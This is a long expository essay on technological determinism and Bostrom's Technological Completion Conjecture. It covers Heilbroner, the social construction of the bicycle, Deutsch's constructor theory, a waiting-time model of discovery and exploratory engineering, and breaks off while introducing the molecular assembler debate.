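# Technological determinism and the end of invention: would every possible technology be discovered, and would AI get us there?

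## What does technological determinism claim?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic, that it shapes society, or both. A determinist might explain the factory system by the steam engine, or expect the telephone to have arrived at about the same date whoever was working on it. In *Technological or Media Determinism*, Chandler tentatively credits the term to the American economist and sociologist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929). Chandler calls determinism a "prime mover" theory, in which technology is the primary cause of social change. He also warns that modern sociologists often use the word as a term of abuse, which means that much of the writing about determinism comes from people who reject it.

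The argument is older than the term "technological determinism". Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, dates the modern debate from that remark. Scholars still dispute whether Marx was a determinist himself.

### Two theses under one name

The definition joins two theses, and a person can hold either without the other.

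According to the autonomy thesis, technology comes mainly from earlier technology. Each technical step makes others possible, inventors take them, and kings, markets and taste have little effect on the order of inventions. On this view, once people knew how steam expands and could cast accurate iron cylinders, someone was going to build a steam engine.

The thesis that technology shapes society concerns what happens after a technology is invented. For example, powered machinery ran at one site and on one schedule, so its operators had to come to that site and keep those hours. On this view, the machinery explains factory discipline. The anthropologist Leslie White gave an extreme version of the thesis in 1949, which Chandler quotes. White divided a culture into three layers, with technology at the bottom, social arrangements in the middle and philosophy on top, and claimed that the bottom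 layer determines the other two.

A historian could think that government money decided which weapons physicists built, and also that those weapons remade world politics. Inventions could also come in a fixed order while each society chooses what to do with them. Writers on both sides often switch between the two theses, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted determinist claims in another way, by asking what does the determining. He found three readings:

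- **Norm-based.** A society comes to judge everything by efficiency and productivity and sets its political and ethical standards aside. Technology then seems to run by itself, because nobody asks anything else of it.
- **Law-like** (Bimber's word is "nomological"). Given the present state of technology and the laws of nature, only one course of social change is possible, whatever people want.
- **Unintended consequences.** Inventions have effects that nobody foresaw, as the car changed the layout of American cities, and so they partly escape the control of their makers.

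Bimber then asked which of these readings is both technological and deterministic. The norm-based reading is not really technological, because it explains outcomes by people's values. The unintended-consequences reading is not really deterministic, because people can fail to foresee an outcome even when others were possible. That leaves the law-like reading. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of Smith's volume, reports that Bimber found any theory of history that strict implausible and wanted to drop the language of determinism altogether. His classification is useful, but his recommendation seems less so, because it implies that nearly everyone called a technological determinist was not one, and it leaves open how much of the history of technology could have gone differently.

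### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

The standard example of the law-like reading is *Do Machines Make History?*, in which the economist Heilbroner (1967) argued that the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society must go through the age of the hand-mill before it can reach the steam-mill, master steam before it can reach the hydroelectric plant, and live with electricity before it can reach nuclear power. He limited the claim to societies that want a technology of production and put effort into one. He also distinguished a device from a technology. Hero of Alexandria, for example, built a small steam engine in antiquity, but no steam-powered industry came of it.

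Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence but said they did not amount to proof. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests they are working along a common frontier. Technology also makes few leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he thought many scientists would be willing to predict the general level of technical capability 25 or even 50 years ahead, though not the dates of particular discoveries.

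His account of the causes is more persuasive than the evidence. People cannot apply knowledge that they do not have. They also need material competence. James Watt and Matthew Boulton knew what they wanted from a steam engine but struggled to make the piston fit the cylinder, and Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator came before the industry that could have made it practical. One good workshop is not enough, because many industries have to be able to change their products to suit a new machine. That requires specialisation, which depends on a large stock of capital that a society accumulates slowly.

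This explains why an invention cannot come too early, but it does not show that only one invention can come next. If B and C both depend on A, then A comes first, but that doesn't determine whether B precedes C or whether a society ever develops C. Prerequisites therefore allow several possible sequences, while Heilbroner needed there to be only one. In a footnote, he quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner read such clusters as a sign that inventions have common causes, but they are equally good evidence that many devices can supply the same capability. History might therefore be much more fixed in what people become able to do than in which machines they use to do it.

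Heilbroner was more cautious about the effects of technology. He thought that machinery does dictate the mix of skills in a workforce and how much supervision it needs. But the Soviet Union called itself socialist while using technology much like that of capitalist countries, so Heilbroner wrote that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had said that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*. He also repeated Gilfillan's warning about easy explanations, such as the engineers' claim that the typewriter brought women into offices. Japan had women office workers but almost no typewriters. Heilbroner settled for a "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James, in which technology strongly influences how work is organised but leaves much of politics open.

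Heilbroner also conceded, on the autonomy thesis, that even repeated independent invention may not be enough to establish a technology. Inventors introduced interchangeable parts in France and then, independently, in England, but the system failed to take root in both countries for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, high wages and no guild traditions. Heilbroner ended by treating determinism as the problem of a historical period in which technical change is powerful and the public bodies that might guide it are still rudimentary.

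### Autonomous technology

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul was much less hopeful about guidance. *The Technological Society*, which appeared in French in 1954, is about what he called technique, which Chandler quotes him as defining as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency". That covers office procedure and propaganda as well as machines. Ellul argued, roughly, that when one of two competing methods is measurably more efficient, the person choosing between them has no real choice, because picking the less efficient one means failing at the job. When this happens in every office and workshop, technique as a whole develops in a direction that nobody chose. Autonomy in this sense requires only that nobody can decide on other grounds without suffering for it, and not that machines have wills of their own. This puts Ellul close to Bimber's norm-based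 reading.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, examined the same fear in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. For example, an agency that has built a huge technical apparatus for one project looks for more projects that will use it. Winner later compared modern societies to sleepwalkers because they adopt new ways of living without examining them. This picture is milder than Ellul's because societies could still begin to examine what they adopt.

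### The bicycle, and the case for social construction

In the 1980s a group of sociologists attacked the basis of the autonomy thesis. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, objected to histories that arrange past inventions in a line leading to whatever is in use today. In the usual history of the bicycle, their example, the high-wheeled penny-farthing gives way to Lawson's Bicyclette, which had a low front wheel and a chain drive to the rear, and then to the modern machine. The other designs of the time appear as amusing mistakes. But in the 1880s the Bicyclette failed commercially, while some of the supposed mistakes, high-wheelers modified for safety, did sell.

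Pinch and Bijker therefore asked which groups cared about the bicycle and what problem each saw in it. The riders of the high-wheeler were "young men of means and nerve" who wanted it for sport. Women were not supposed to ride one and used tricycles instead. In 1885 a magazine advised a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some villagers disliked cyclists enough to throw stones at them and push sticks into their wheels. These groups made conflicting demands on the design, and not every solution was technical. The problem of riding a high-wheeler in a skirt could be solved by changing the frame or by accepting women in trousers.

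Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists did not see vibration as a problem, the public thought the tyre hideous, and most engineers considered it a monstrosity. Then someone fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. The crowd laughed until the bicycle outpaced every rival, and soon no serious racer would use anything else. On Pinch and Bijker's account, the cyclists and the public accepted the tyre as a solution to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible, and never as a cure for vibration.

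Constructivists call the settling of such a dispute closure. Klein and Kleinman (2002) explain in *The Social Construction of Technology* that design work continues until the artefact no longer poses a problem to any relevant group. Makers sometimes try to reach closure by claiming that the problem is solved. An advertisement for the Facile, a modified high-wheeler, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew the machine was risky. On the constructivist view, the safety bicycle has no single date of invention. It took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898, for everyone to use the term to mean a bicycle with low wheels, a rear chain, a diamond frame and air tyres.

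This is good evidence that a device's form can depend on who uses it, but weaker evidence that technology has no logic of its own. The air tyre won because it was faster, and no negotiation could have made it faster. Pinch and Bijker answer that making the race track the test was a social choice. That is true, but once people had chosen the test, they could not choose the result. Brey explains in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that stricter constructivists cannot say this, because they hold that an analyst should stay neutral about whether a device really works and should explain both success and failure by the beliefs and bargaining of social groups. Milder constructivists allow the device's properties to be part of the explanation. In a 1991 attack on constructivism, Winner complained, among other things, that it ignores any dynamics beyond the groups it studies,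 including any autonomous properties of technology. Brey thinks this is the only one of Winner's criticisms that applies to the method itself. The others concern matters that constructivists chose to leave out, such as the people who are affected by a technology but had no part in designing it.

### Momentum, scale and competition

The New Atlantis' *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* describes the influential collection of essays that Hughes, a historian of technology, assembled with Pinch and Bijker in 1987. His own idea allows for determinism that increases as a technology develops. Hughes studied electric power, and by a power system he meant the generators and lines together with the utilities, banks and factories around them. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarizes his finding that social pulls and constraints set the course of development jointly with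 the possibilities in the technical material. People can steer a young system, but as it grows it acquires what Hughes called technological momentum and becomes hard to steer.

In *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg describes part of how this happens. A power company becomes more efficient by serving a wide area whose customers need electricity at different hours, so grids spread until they cover continents. Large firms buy up their smaller suppliers and try to control the unions that represent their workers. Each step absorbs something that might have pushed the system off course. A constructivist who studies the early years of electric lighting and a determinist who studies the mature grid could therefore both be right about their periods.

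In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a more general way to reconcile determinists and constructivists. He treated determinism as a family of claims that put more emphasis on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society, which makes the disagreement one of degree. He then argued that each side may be right under particular conditions, the most prominent being the scale of analysis. Someone who studies a handful of firms over ten years sees advertisers, patent suits and disputes over clothing, while someone who compares the armies and industries of rival states over two centuries sees them growing alike.

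Dafoe also proposed an explanation, which he called military–economic adaptationism, for the pattern at the large scale. Societies adopt different machines and build different institutions around them, and some combinations yield more wealth or military power. The states that have them expand, and their rivals copy them or lose ground. Over time, the surviving societies come to resemble one another in the traits that competition rewards, even if nobody wants that result. Heilbroner's argument explained how a lack of knowledge and skill holds a society back, but it lacked a force that pushes a society forward, as a dangerous neighbour does. Dafoe regarded his mechanism as a special case of a broader theory of selection that also covers the constructivists' cases, such as cyclists choosing among bicycles by other standards. The mechanism would weaken if a world government, or a treaty that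 states kept, reduced the competition, and it can select only among things that somebody has already tried.

### Path, destination and use

"Technology is determined" can therefore mean at least three things. The path may be fixed, so that inventions arrive in one order and roughly one form. The destination may be fixed, so that a civilisation that keeps doing research ends up with the same capabilities, whatever order it discovers them in. Or the use may be fixed, so that societies will adopt a capability once it exists and put it to much the same purposes.

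If the path is fixed and nobody stops along it, the destination is fixed too, but many paths could lead to the same destination. The bicycle is evidence against a fixed path, at least for the details of devices, but it has no bearing on whether a society that kept tinkering would have ended up with fast and safe pedal-powered transport. Gilfillan's 21 means of flying also fit this pattern of many routes to one ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is only about the destination, since it holds that continued research eventually yields every important capability that is possible.

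Discovering a technology is separate from whether and how people use it. The French and the English had interchangeable parts but did little with them, and similar factories served Soviet planners and American shareholders. A 2025 essay by the AI company Mechanize goes well beyond Bostrom's conjecture by treating the full automation of work as inevitable. Dafoe's competition mechanism also applies mainly to use, because competition gives a state a strong reason to adopt what its rivals already have and a less direct reason to look for what nobody has found.

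## What exactly is supposed to happen in the end?

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) makes the cautious claim that if technological development continues on a broad front, people will in the long run obtain most of the important basic capabilities that technology could give them. His bolder claim, the Technological Completion Conjecture, is that people will sooner or later obtain all of them if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

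The main difference is that the conjecture is about "all" such technologies and the cautious form is about "most", so a single permanent exception would refute only the conjecture. Bostrom remarks that someone might find the underlying idea plausible without believing that the conjecture is strictly true, and could then look for the exceptions. Some paraphrases are bolder. The EA Forum's wiki entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, extends the claim to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, omitting the words "important" and "basic", and without them the claim is almost certainly false.

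### The terms of the conjecture

The conjecture applies only if research efforts continue, so it is not a forecast. A war that killed everyone in 2100 would not refute it, because research would have ceased. Bostrom points out that a person can accept the conjecture and still expect research to end too soon, and much of his paper is about extinction, repeated collapse and stagnation. The word "effectively" presumably rules out a token effort, such as one surviving laboratory that repeats old experiments. Bostrom doesn't otherwise specify how many people must do research, how fast they must work or what they must work on.

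Bostrom defines technology as any useful information that people can pass on through culture. This includes language, double-entry bookkeeping and the information needed to make tractors, but not the tractors themselves. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, even if nobody knows how to build it. Engineers can sometimes show by calculation that a machine is possible long before they can make it.

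Bostrom does not define "basic capability", but the claim would fail without some such restriction. His Oxford colleague Sandberg grants in *Differential Technology Development* that the number of potential machines grows exponentially with the number of components, so even some fairly simple ones will never be built. Ten kinds of part and a hundred places to put them allow 10^100 arrangements, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. No civilisation could build them all, but none needs to, because most would do nothing new. Babbage designed his mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers completed most of it only in 1991, decades after electronic computers had supplied the same capability. If nobody had ever built it, that would not have counted against the conjecture.

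"Important" is harder to define. If it means that people want a capability badly enough to keep working on it, the conjecture is nearly true by definition. The rest of Bostrom's paper suggests a stronger reading, since it deals with large features of the human condition, such as how long people live, whether machine intelligence surpasses biological intelligence, and whether life from Earth spreads through the galaxy. He notes that people could expect to live roughly a thousand years if their yearly risk of dying stayed at its age-20 level. On this reading, control over ageing is important even in a society that has lost interest in it, and the conjecture implies that such a society will get it anyway.

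Finally, Bostrom's phrase "will be obtained" gives no date. In *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, the organiser of a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* asked when "eventually" usually is and suggested some inventions that might have come much earlier. People apparently flew paper lanterns on hot air before the year 200, but nobody went up in a hot air balloon until 1783. Suitcases got wheels in the 1970s. The organiser had not looked into these cases, but if they are right, a civilisation can have the ingredients of a useful invention for well over a thousand years and not put them together. No delay, however long, is evidence against the conjecture, because people might still find the technology later. This makes the conjecture very hard to test, and a critic needs an argument that some obstacle is permanent.

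Sandberg prefers a looser reading of "obtained", in which an advanced civilisation has every significant capability or could get a missing one if somebody, perhaps one person or a small group, needed or wanted it. This is easier to defend than Bostrom's wording, because a capability that nobody bothers to develop no longer counts as an exception. It also changes the claim from what people will do to what they could do.

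### Two ways to be wrong

Bostrom says the conjecture is not a tautology, because it could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people would never develop it, however long they tried. Or there might be a capability that people could have developed but never will, even though they continue to do research in general. We can call the first an unreachable capability and the second a neglected capability.

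His argument is mainly about neglected technologies. Funding one field instead of another changes which capabilities come first, but he expects the others to arrive eventually. People may stumble on an indirect way to get the same capability, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected technology so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

A thought experiment from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* shows how the second route might work. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had realised in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He persuades his colleagues to publish nothing, and the American government closes down nuclear physics. Bostrom thinks the secret would still get out. As physics advanced, any inventive science student could have the insight, not just a genius. Scientists abroad would find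 it independently. Even if civilisation collapsed and forgot the idea, people would rediscover it once they took up nuclear physics again. Nobody would need to fund research into such bombs. The story is fiction, though, and it concerns an idea close to a busy field of research. A capability that had little to do with anything else people studied would get much less help from other research.

The same limitation affects an image that Bostrom uses in a note to the 2009 paper. He pictures the capabilities as a large box and research as sand poured into it. The way one pours the sand determines where the piles build up first, but with enough pouring the whole box fills. It fills because it is finite and because sand slides off a high pile into the hollows around it. The sliding corresponds to discoveries in one field making another field easier. If a wall divided the box, sand poured on one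 side would reach the other only after piling up to the top of the wall.

Bostrom's best argument about the unreachable capability comes from his discussion of whether technology could level off for good. If a goal is difficult only because it takes a great many feasible steps, people can reach it, but it will take a long time. A permanent barrier would have to involve another kind of difficulty, such as a hugely complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. Such a barrier would also have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other route to a radically changed human condition, which Bostrom finds unlikely.

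This is a good reason to doubt that technology will level off soon, but it is not enough to establish the conjecture. A civilisation can escape a plateau with one open route to one transforming capability, but the conjecture is true only if every important capability has an open route. A complexity barrier that blocked just one of them would refute it, even if progress continued everywhere else.

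### Many paths to one destination

Bostrom's claim is much weaker than Heilbroner's claim that technology has a single avenue of advance. He allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at a different time and place, or might not happen at all, with "a slow and steady trickle of invention" instead. He even allows that history could go either way at some points and end up with quite different technological systems. He only denies that these differences affect which important capabilities people have in the long run. Elsewhere in the paper, he compares long-range prediction to predicting a journey, where one may have no idea where a traveller will be after an hour but still know where she will be after five.

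Sandberg says the conjecture amounts, in a sense, to denying that technology is path-dependent. He accepts that early choices shape what people can do for a while, but expects the effect to wear off. He notes that most studies of path dependence cover fairly short spans of history, whereas the conjecture is about the whole span. So showing that some choice still matters after a century would not refute Bostrom, nor would a few centuries of converging inventions prove him right.

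In one respect, however, Bostrom's conjecture is bolder than a theory of a fixed path. It allows inventions to come in different orders but holds that no important capability will be left out. Even if inventions could come in only one order, some capabilities might never be reached, and Heilbroner did not argue that his single path leads to everything worth having.

Bostrom also writes that obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. Nuclear explosives, for instance, could in principle move earth for huge civil engineering projects, an idea the United States pursued as Project Plowshare, but nobody uses them to dig canals. He thinks the effects of the final set of capabilities may depend on the order in which they came, the laws and cultures in place when they came, people's choices and chance.

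### Deutsch's dichotomy

The physicist David Deutsch makes a broader claim than Bostrom, whose conjecture covers only important basic capabilities. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he writes that every physical transformation anyone might propose, including one with a set time and set resources, is either impossible because the laws of nature forbid it or "achievable, given the right knowledge".

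Deutsch (2012) gives the argument in *Constructor Theory*. Constructor theory is his attempt to restate physics as an account of which tasks are possible, which are impossible, and why. A constructor is anything that can carry out a task and remain able to do it again, such as a catalyst or a factory. Suppose nobody ever performs some task to better than a certain accuracy. That might be an accident, or it might be due to what Deutsch calls a parochial obstacle, meaning that people lack the knowledge or the wealth. The only other explanation is an obstacle that must remain whatever anyone learns. But then the statement that it must remain would express a law of nature, and the task would have been impossible all along. Deutsch concludes that no task can be both possible and forever out of reach of knowledge.

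If so, there seems to be no room for Bostrom's unreachable capability. But the two men define "possible" differently. Deutsch counts emergent laws as laws of nature. These hold for large, complicated systems and may not follow from the laws for particles. Suppose one such law prevented anyone from building an error-intolerant system above a certain complexity. Deutsch would call that system impossible. Bostrom, who requires only consistency with physical laws and material constraints, might have to call it possible but unreachable, which would be an exception to his conjecture. Deutsch's argument therefore shifts some of the difficulty to working out what the laws are.

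The dichotomy can also sound like a tautology, as if it said only that people who know how to solve a problem know how to solve it. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a commentary on his work, raises this worry and answers that the substantive claim is Deutsch's denial of any barriers to knowledge. That answer seems right, but the argument about laws of nature does not by itself show that there are no such barriers. It shows that the right knowledge would be enough for any possible task, but people might never find that knowledge. If a civilisation searched for ever without finding it, the ability to do the task would be another example of Bostrom's unreachable capability.

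Constructor theorists say explicitly that possible things may never happen. According to *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015), calling a task possible does not imply that anyone will ever build a constructor for it and supply it with the right materials. Deutsch thus claims more than Bostrom about what people could achieve and much less about what they will achieve. In his 2012 paper, he writes that for almost every possible transformation, the story of how it could happen is a story about people. They would have to create the knowledge and keep the proposal to use it while rejecting rival proposals, which depends partly on their moral ideas. Bostrom's neglected capability is consistent with this account.

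Deutsch also distinguishes between performing a task with a machine that already exists and performing it from scratch, which includes building the machine out of naturally occurring resources. He calls the from-scratch version "pharaonic", after the pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks. The conjecture requires the pharaonic version, since that is what a civilisation always faces, and Deutsch notes that whether it is possible depends partly on local conditions. But a conjectured principle of constructor theory, the composition principle, would support Bostrom's point about long chains of steps. Under this principle, which *Constructor theory of time* (2025) uses, any combination of possible tasks is itself possible.

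In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch says that progress is unbounded and doesn't have to end in catastrophe or "some sort of completion", as The Marginalian (2011) reports. He and Bostrom could agree about every particular technology and still disagree about whether anyone will ever finish inventing.

### Discovery as a waiting time

Bostrom gives no equation for the conjecture. The restatement that follows is not his, and it borrows the standard mathematics of waiting times. Let h(t) be the discovery rate of one technology: the chance per year, at time t, that people find it, given that they have not found it yet. In a short interval dt the chance of not finding it is 1 − h(t)dt. Multiplying these chances together over all the intervals from now on gives

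P(never found) = exp(−∫ h(t) dt),

where the integral runs from now to infinity. The integral is the cumulative discovery rate. If it is infinite, the chance of never finding the technology is zero. If it is finite, that chance is greater than zero, however long people keep looking.

If a technology has a constant discovery rate of 2% a year, its cumulative rate after T years is 0.02T. This grows without limit, so people are certain to find the technology eventually. The average wait is 50 years, and the chance that it is still undiscovered after a century is exp(−2), or about 14%.

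If the rate starts at 2% a year and halves every decade, its integral over all time is 0.02 × 10/ln 2, or about 0.29, and exp(−0.29) is about 0.75. So there is about a 75% chance that nobody ever finds the technology, even though the rate never reaches zero and nobody stops looking. More than half of the total chance of success falls in the first ten years.

Discovery can still be certain if the rate falls slowly enough. A rate of 1/(50 + t) also starts at 2% but falls more slowly, reaching 1% after 50 years and about 0.1% after a thousand. Its integral over all time is infinite, so discovery is certain, although it may take a very long time.

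| Discovery rate | Still unfound after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% a year | 14% | 0.0000002% | 0% |
| 2%, halving every decade | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1/(50 + t) | 33% | 5% | 0% |

Bostrom relies on the same condition when he discusses civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover. He writes that this cycle will be broken with probability one unless the chance of a breakout falls towards zero fast enough. He does not apply this to single technologies, but it shows that the conjecture requires more than continued research. Continued research may keep the discovery rate above zero, but for every important capability the rate must also stay high enough that its integral over time is infinite.

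We can put Bostrom's argument about neglect in the same terms by treating the discovery rate as the effort people put into a technology multiplied by what each unit of effort achieves. If people lose interest and the effort halves every decade, with nothing else changing, we get the second row of the table, and people will probably never find the technology. But if better instruments and theories double what each unit of effort achieves every decade, the two changes cancel out, the rate stays at 2% and discovery is certain. Whether Bostrom is right about neglected capabilities depends on which change is faster.

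In practice, time may not be infinite. Sandberg mentions that matter will probably decay and that the expansion of the universe limits the resources anyone can reach. If time is finite, the integral ends at some last date and stays finite, so discovery is never strictly certain. This hardly matters for a technology with a constant discovery rate of 2% a year, whose chance of remaining undiscovered for 10,000 years is about 10^−87. It matters more for technologies whose discovery rates are very low or keep falling.

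Finding all important capabilities can be unlikely even when finding each one is very likely. If there are a thousand of them and people have an independent 99.9% chance of finding each one, the chance that they find every one is only about 37%. With the same numbers, Bostrom's cautious version, which says "most" instead of "all", would almost certainly be true.

Suppose there are infinitely many capabilities, and people are certain to find each one eventually but can find only finitely many in any finite period. Then some will still be missing at every date. People can therefore reach an end state in which they have everything only if the list is finite, as Bostrom's box is, or if single discoveries can supply infinitely many capabilities at once. A universal computer is something like such a discovery, because it can run any program that anyone writes for it. If "basic capability" means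 something as general as "can compute whatever is computable", a short list might cover infinitely many particular abilities. But if each of those abilities takes its own discovery, Deutsch is right that progress has no completion.

### Technological maturity

Bostrom later described another end state, which avoids this problem. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, he defined technological maturity as attaining capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He used the idea again in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he also restated the completion conjecture.

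Maturity is a condition that a civilisation may or may not reach, whereas the conjecture is a claim about what happens if research goes on. A civilisation is mature when its overall power is close to the limit, even if some technologies are missing. A mature civilisation could produce nearly as much as physics allows and still lack a cure for one disease. If that cure is possible and important, completion has not yet happened. A mature civilisation could also have an endless supply of small discoveries ahead of it, because it can get close to the maximum even if the list of possible technologies is infinite.

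Bostrom does not treat maturity as guaranteed. One of the existential catastrophes in the 2013 paper is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never becomes technologically mature. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well, and asks what is left for them to do. Human labour would be obsolete, and at technological maturity human nature would be "entirely malleable". *New Book Summary*, a newsletter's digest of the book, mentions "autopotency", the ability to modify oneself and one's own inner states, and notes that there would still be limits to what is possible. Maturity would not necessarily make anyone safe, either, as *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers the possibility that weapons keep their advantage over defences even then.

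## Which technologies are physically possible, and can anyone list them in advance?

The Technological Completion Conjecture covers only possible technologies, so how much it claims depends on what counts as possible. There are at least four tests of possibility, each stricter than the last.

| Test | Example that passes | Why it fails the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible: the description contains no contradiction | A perpetual motion machine, which does work for ever without fuel | Energy conservation forbids it |
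| Allowed by physical law | A library with a printed page for each of 10^100 machine designs | The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms |
| Buildable with the matter and energy available | A Moon rocket, in 1903 | Nobody had the engines, alloys or guidance |
| Buildable by us now | A communications satellite | (no further test) |

A machine that prints the largest prime number fails the first test, because there is no largest prime. Bostrom's definition requires consistency with physical laws and material constraints, which amounts to passing the first three tests. The result of the third test can change over time, because a civilisation that has reached other stars has more matter to work with than one confined to Earth.

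The Moon rocket is a safe example only because engineers later built one. For a machine that nobody has built, people have to argue from their current understanding of physics, which can change. According to a column in Chemistry World, scientists have thought their picture of the world nearly complete before and been very wrong. Cosmologists, for example, did not expect to find that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

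### What makes a task possible

Deutsch's constructor theory makes the second test more precise. In *Constructor Theory*, he calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a machine could perform it or how well the machine could keep its ability to do so. The definition doesn't require a perfect machine because real machines make mistakes and wear out. *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025) describes the same idea as a sequence of machines, each better than the last, that can get as close to perfection as anyone likes. If a law of physics stops the sequence short of perfection, the task is impossible.

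Deutsch's definition of "possible" is stricter than everyday usage. Quantum theory allows a machine that makes rough copies of an unknown quantum bit, but it caps their average fidelity at 5/6. Copying an unknown quantum bit is therefore impossible by Deutsch's definition, although a machine near the cap might still be useful. Making copies that are 80% faithful is a different task, which is possible, so any list of possible technologies has to include the performance required.

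The description of a task must also include its energy sources and waste products. Otherwise a battery-powered toy car would look like a perpetual motion machine until the battery ran down.

Deutsch uses perpetual motion machines to show that the reason a task is impossible matters. An inventor might learn, correctly, that a machine won't turn because one axle exerts too little torque on the wheel. The inventor might then spend years on better axles, even though the conservation of energy rules out every design.

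Checking a machine's parts separately is not enough to tell whether the machine is possible, because two changes that are impossible alone can be possible together. For example, one object can't be heated with energy from nowhere, and another can't be cooled by making its energy vanish. But the first can be heated while the second is cooled, if the amounts of energy are equal, because the energy can move from one object to the other.

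Constructor theory also does not specify how long a constructor would take to perform a task, as *Constructor theory of time* explains. A task could therefore be possible in this sense and still take longer than any civilisation lasts, unless its description includes a time limit.

### Calculating what nobody can build yet

Constructor theory provides a definition, but someone still has to find out which machines satisfy it. Bostrom suggests using what the American engineer Eric Drexler called "theoretical applied science", or exploratory engineering, which applies established physical laws and computer simulation to work out what a machine could do before anyone can make it. LessWrong's *exploratory engineering* compares this to the first phase of ordinary design, except that the aim is to learn what future manufacturing could produce rather than to manufacture the product. Bostrom grants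 that the method won't always give a definitive yes or no, but thinks it is arguably the best one available.

Drexler's model, in a passage that Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes, was the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky published a calculation of how fast a rocket can go. A rocket gains speed by throwing gas backwards. If the gas leaves at speed v relative to the rocket, conservation of momentum gives

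final speed = v × ln(starting mass / final mass),

ignoring gravity and air resistance. To escape from the Earth a rocket needs about 11.2 km/s. Burning hydrogen with oxygen can produce exhaust at about 4.4 km/s, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one, which is difficult but conceivable. If the exhaust left at only 1 km/s, which is generous for a simple gunpowder rocket, the ratio would be about 73,000. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that Tsiolkovsky reached this conclusion about liquid fuel 41 years before any rocket reached space.

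His calculation is much better at showing that something can be done than that it can't. One workable design shows that space travel is possible, but the failure of gunpowder is little evidence about other solid fuels. In 1961 NASA's Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit using only solid fuel.

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed communication satellites in 1945, about 19 years ahead of time by Epoch AI's count. His proposal used the fact that a satellite about 36,000 km above the equator goes round the Earth once a day and so appears to stand still. From that height it has a line of sight to more than a third of the Earth's surface, so three evenly spaced satellites can relay signals almost everywhere except near the poles. Clarke got the device wrong, because he imagined crewed space stations, but he foresaw the capability, which is what matters for Bostrom's conjecture.

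Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg applied the method to a much more ambitious project, colonising the entire reachable universe. According to Epoch AI, they took a 1980s design for a probe that copies itself, added a procedure for taking planets apart, worked through the physics, and concluded that humanity could launch the project within decades. The energy is less of a problem than one might expect. A one-tonne probe at half the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 1.4 × 10^19 joules, roughly what the world uses in eight days and what the Sun gives off in less than a ten-millionth of a second. An energy calculation can't answer the harder question of whether a machine can land on an unfamiliar body and build a working copy of itself from the rock.

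These cases are not a random sample. Epoch AI says that it chose its examples to illustrate the point and that the record might look much worse with all the failures included. People remember Tsiolkovsky because rockets worked. Some failures would be hard to count even if people remembered them, because a claim that something is possible has no deadline. A proposal from 1920 that nobody has built might be mistaken, or it might need better materials. To measure the method's reliability, someone would have to collect the calculations from some period, regardless of outcome, and check how many were correct.

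Epoch AI answers that futurists' record of forecasting is not so bad, and that finding a plausible route to a technology is easier than predicting when it will arrive. Tsiolkovsky's equation would be correct even if every other exploratory engineer had been wrong. The selection problem therefore matters most when somebody asks us to trust a new calculation because the old ones succeeded. The rocket and the satellite each depended on a few quantities that people could already measure, while the replicating probe depends on many machines that nobody has built.

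### The dispute over molecular assemblers

Drexler's own proposal shows how hard it can be to find out whether a technology is physically possible. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), he described assemblers, tiny machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and build products atom by atom. In *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990), Garfinkel observed that people were already arguing about whether the technology would be a blessing or a problem, while nobody was publishing critiques of whether it could work. The first part of the critique is titled "Chemistry says it can't happen".

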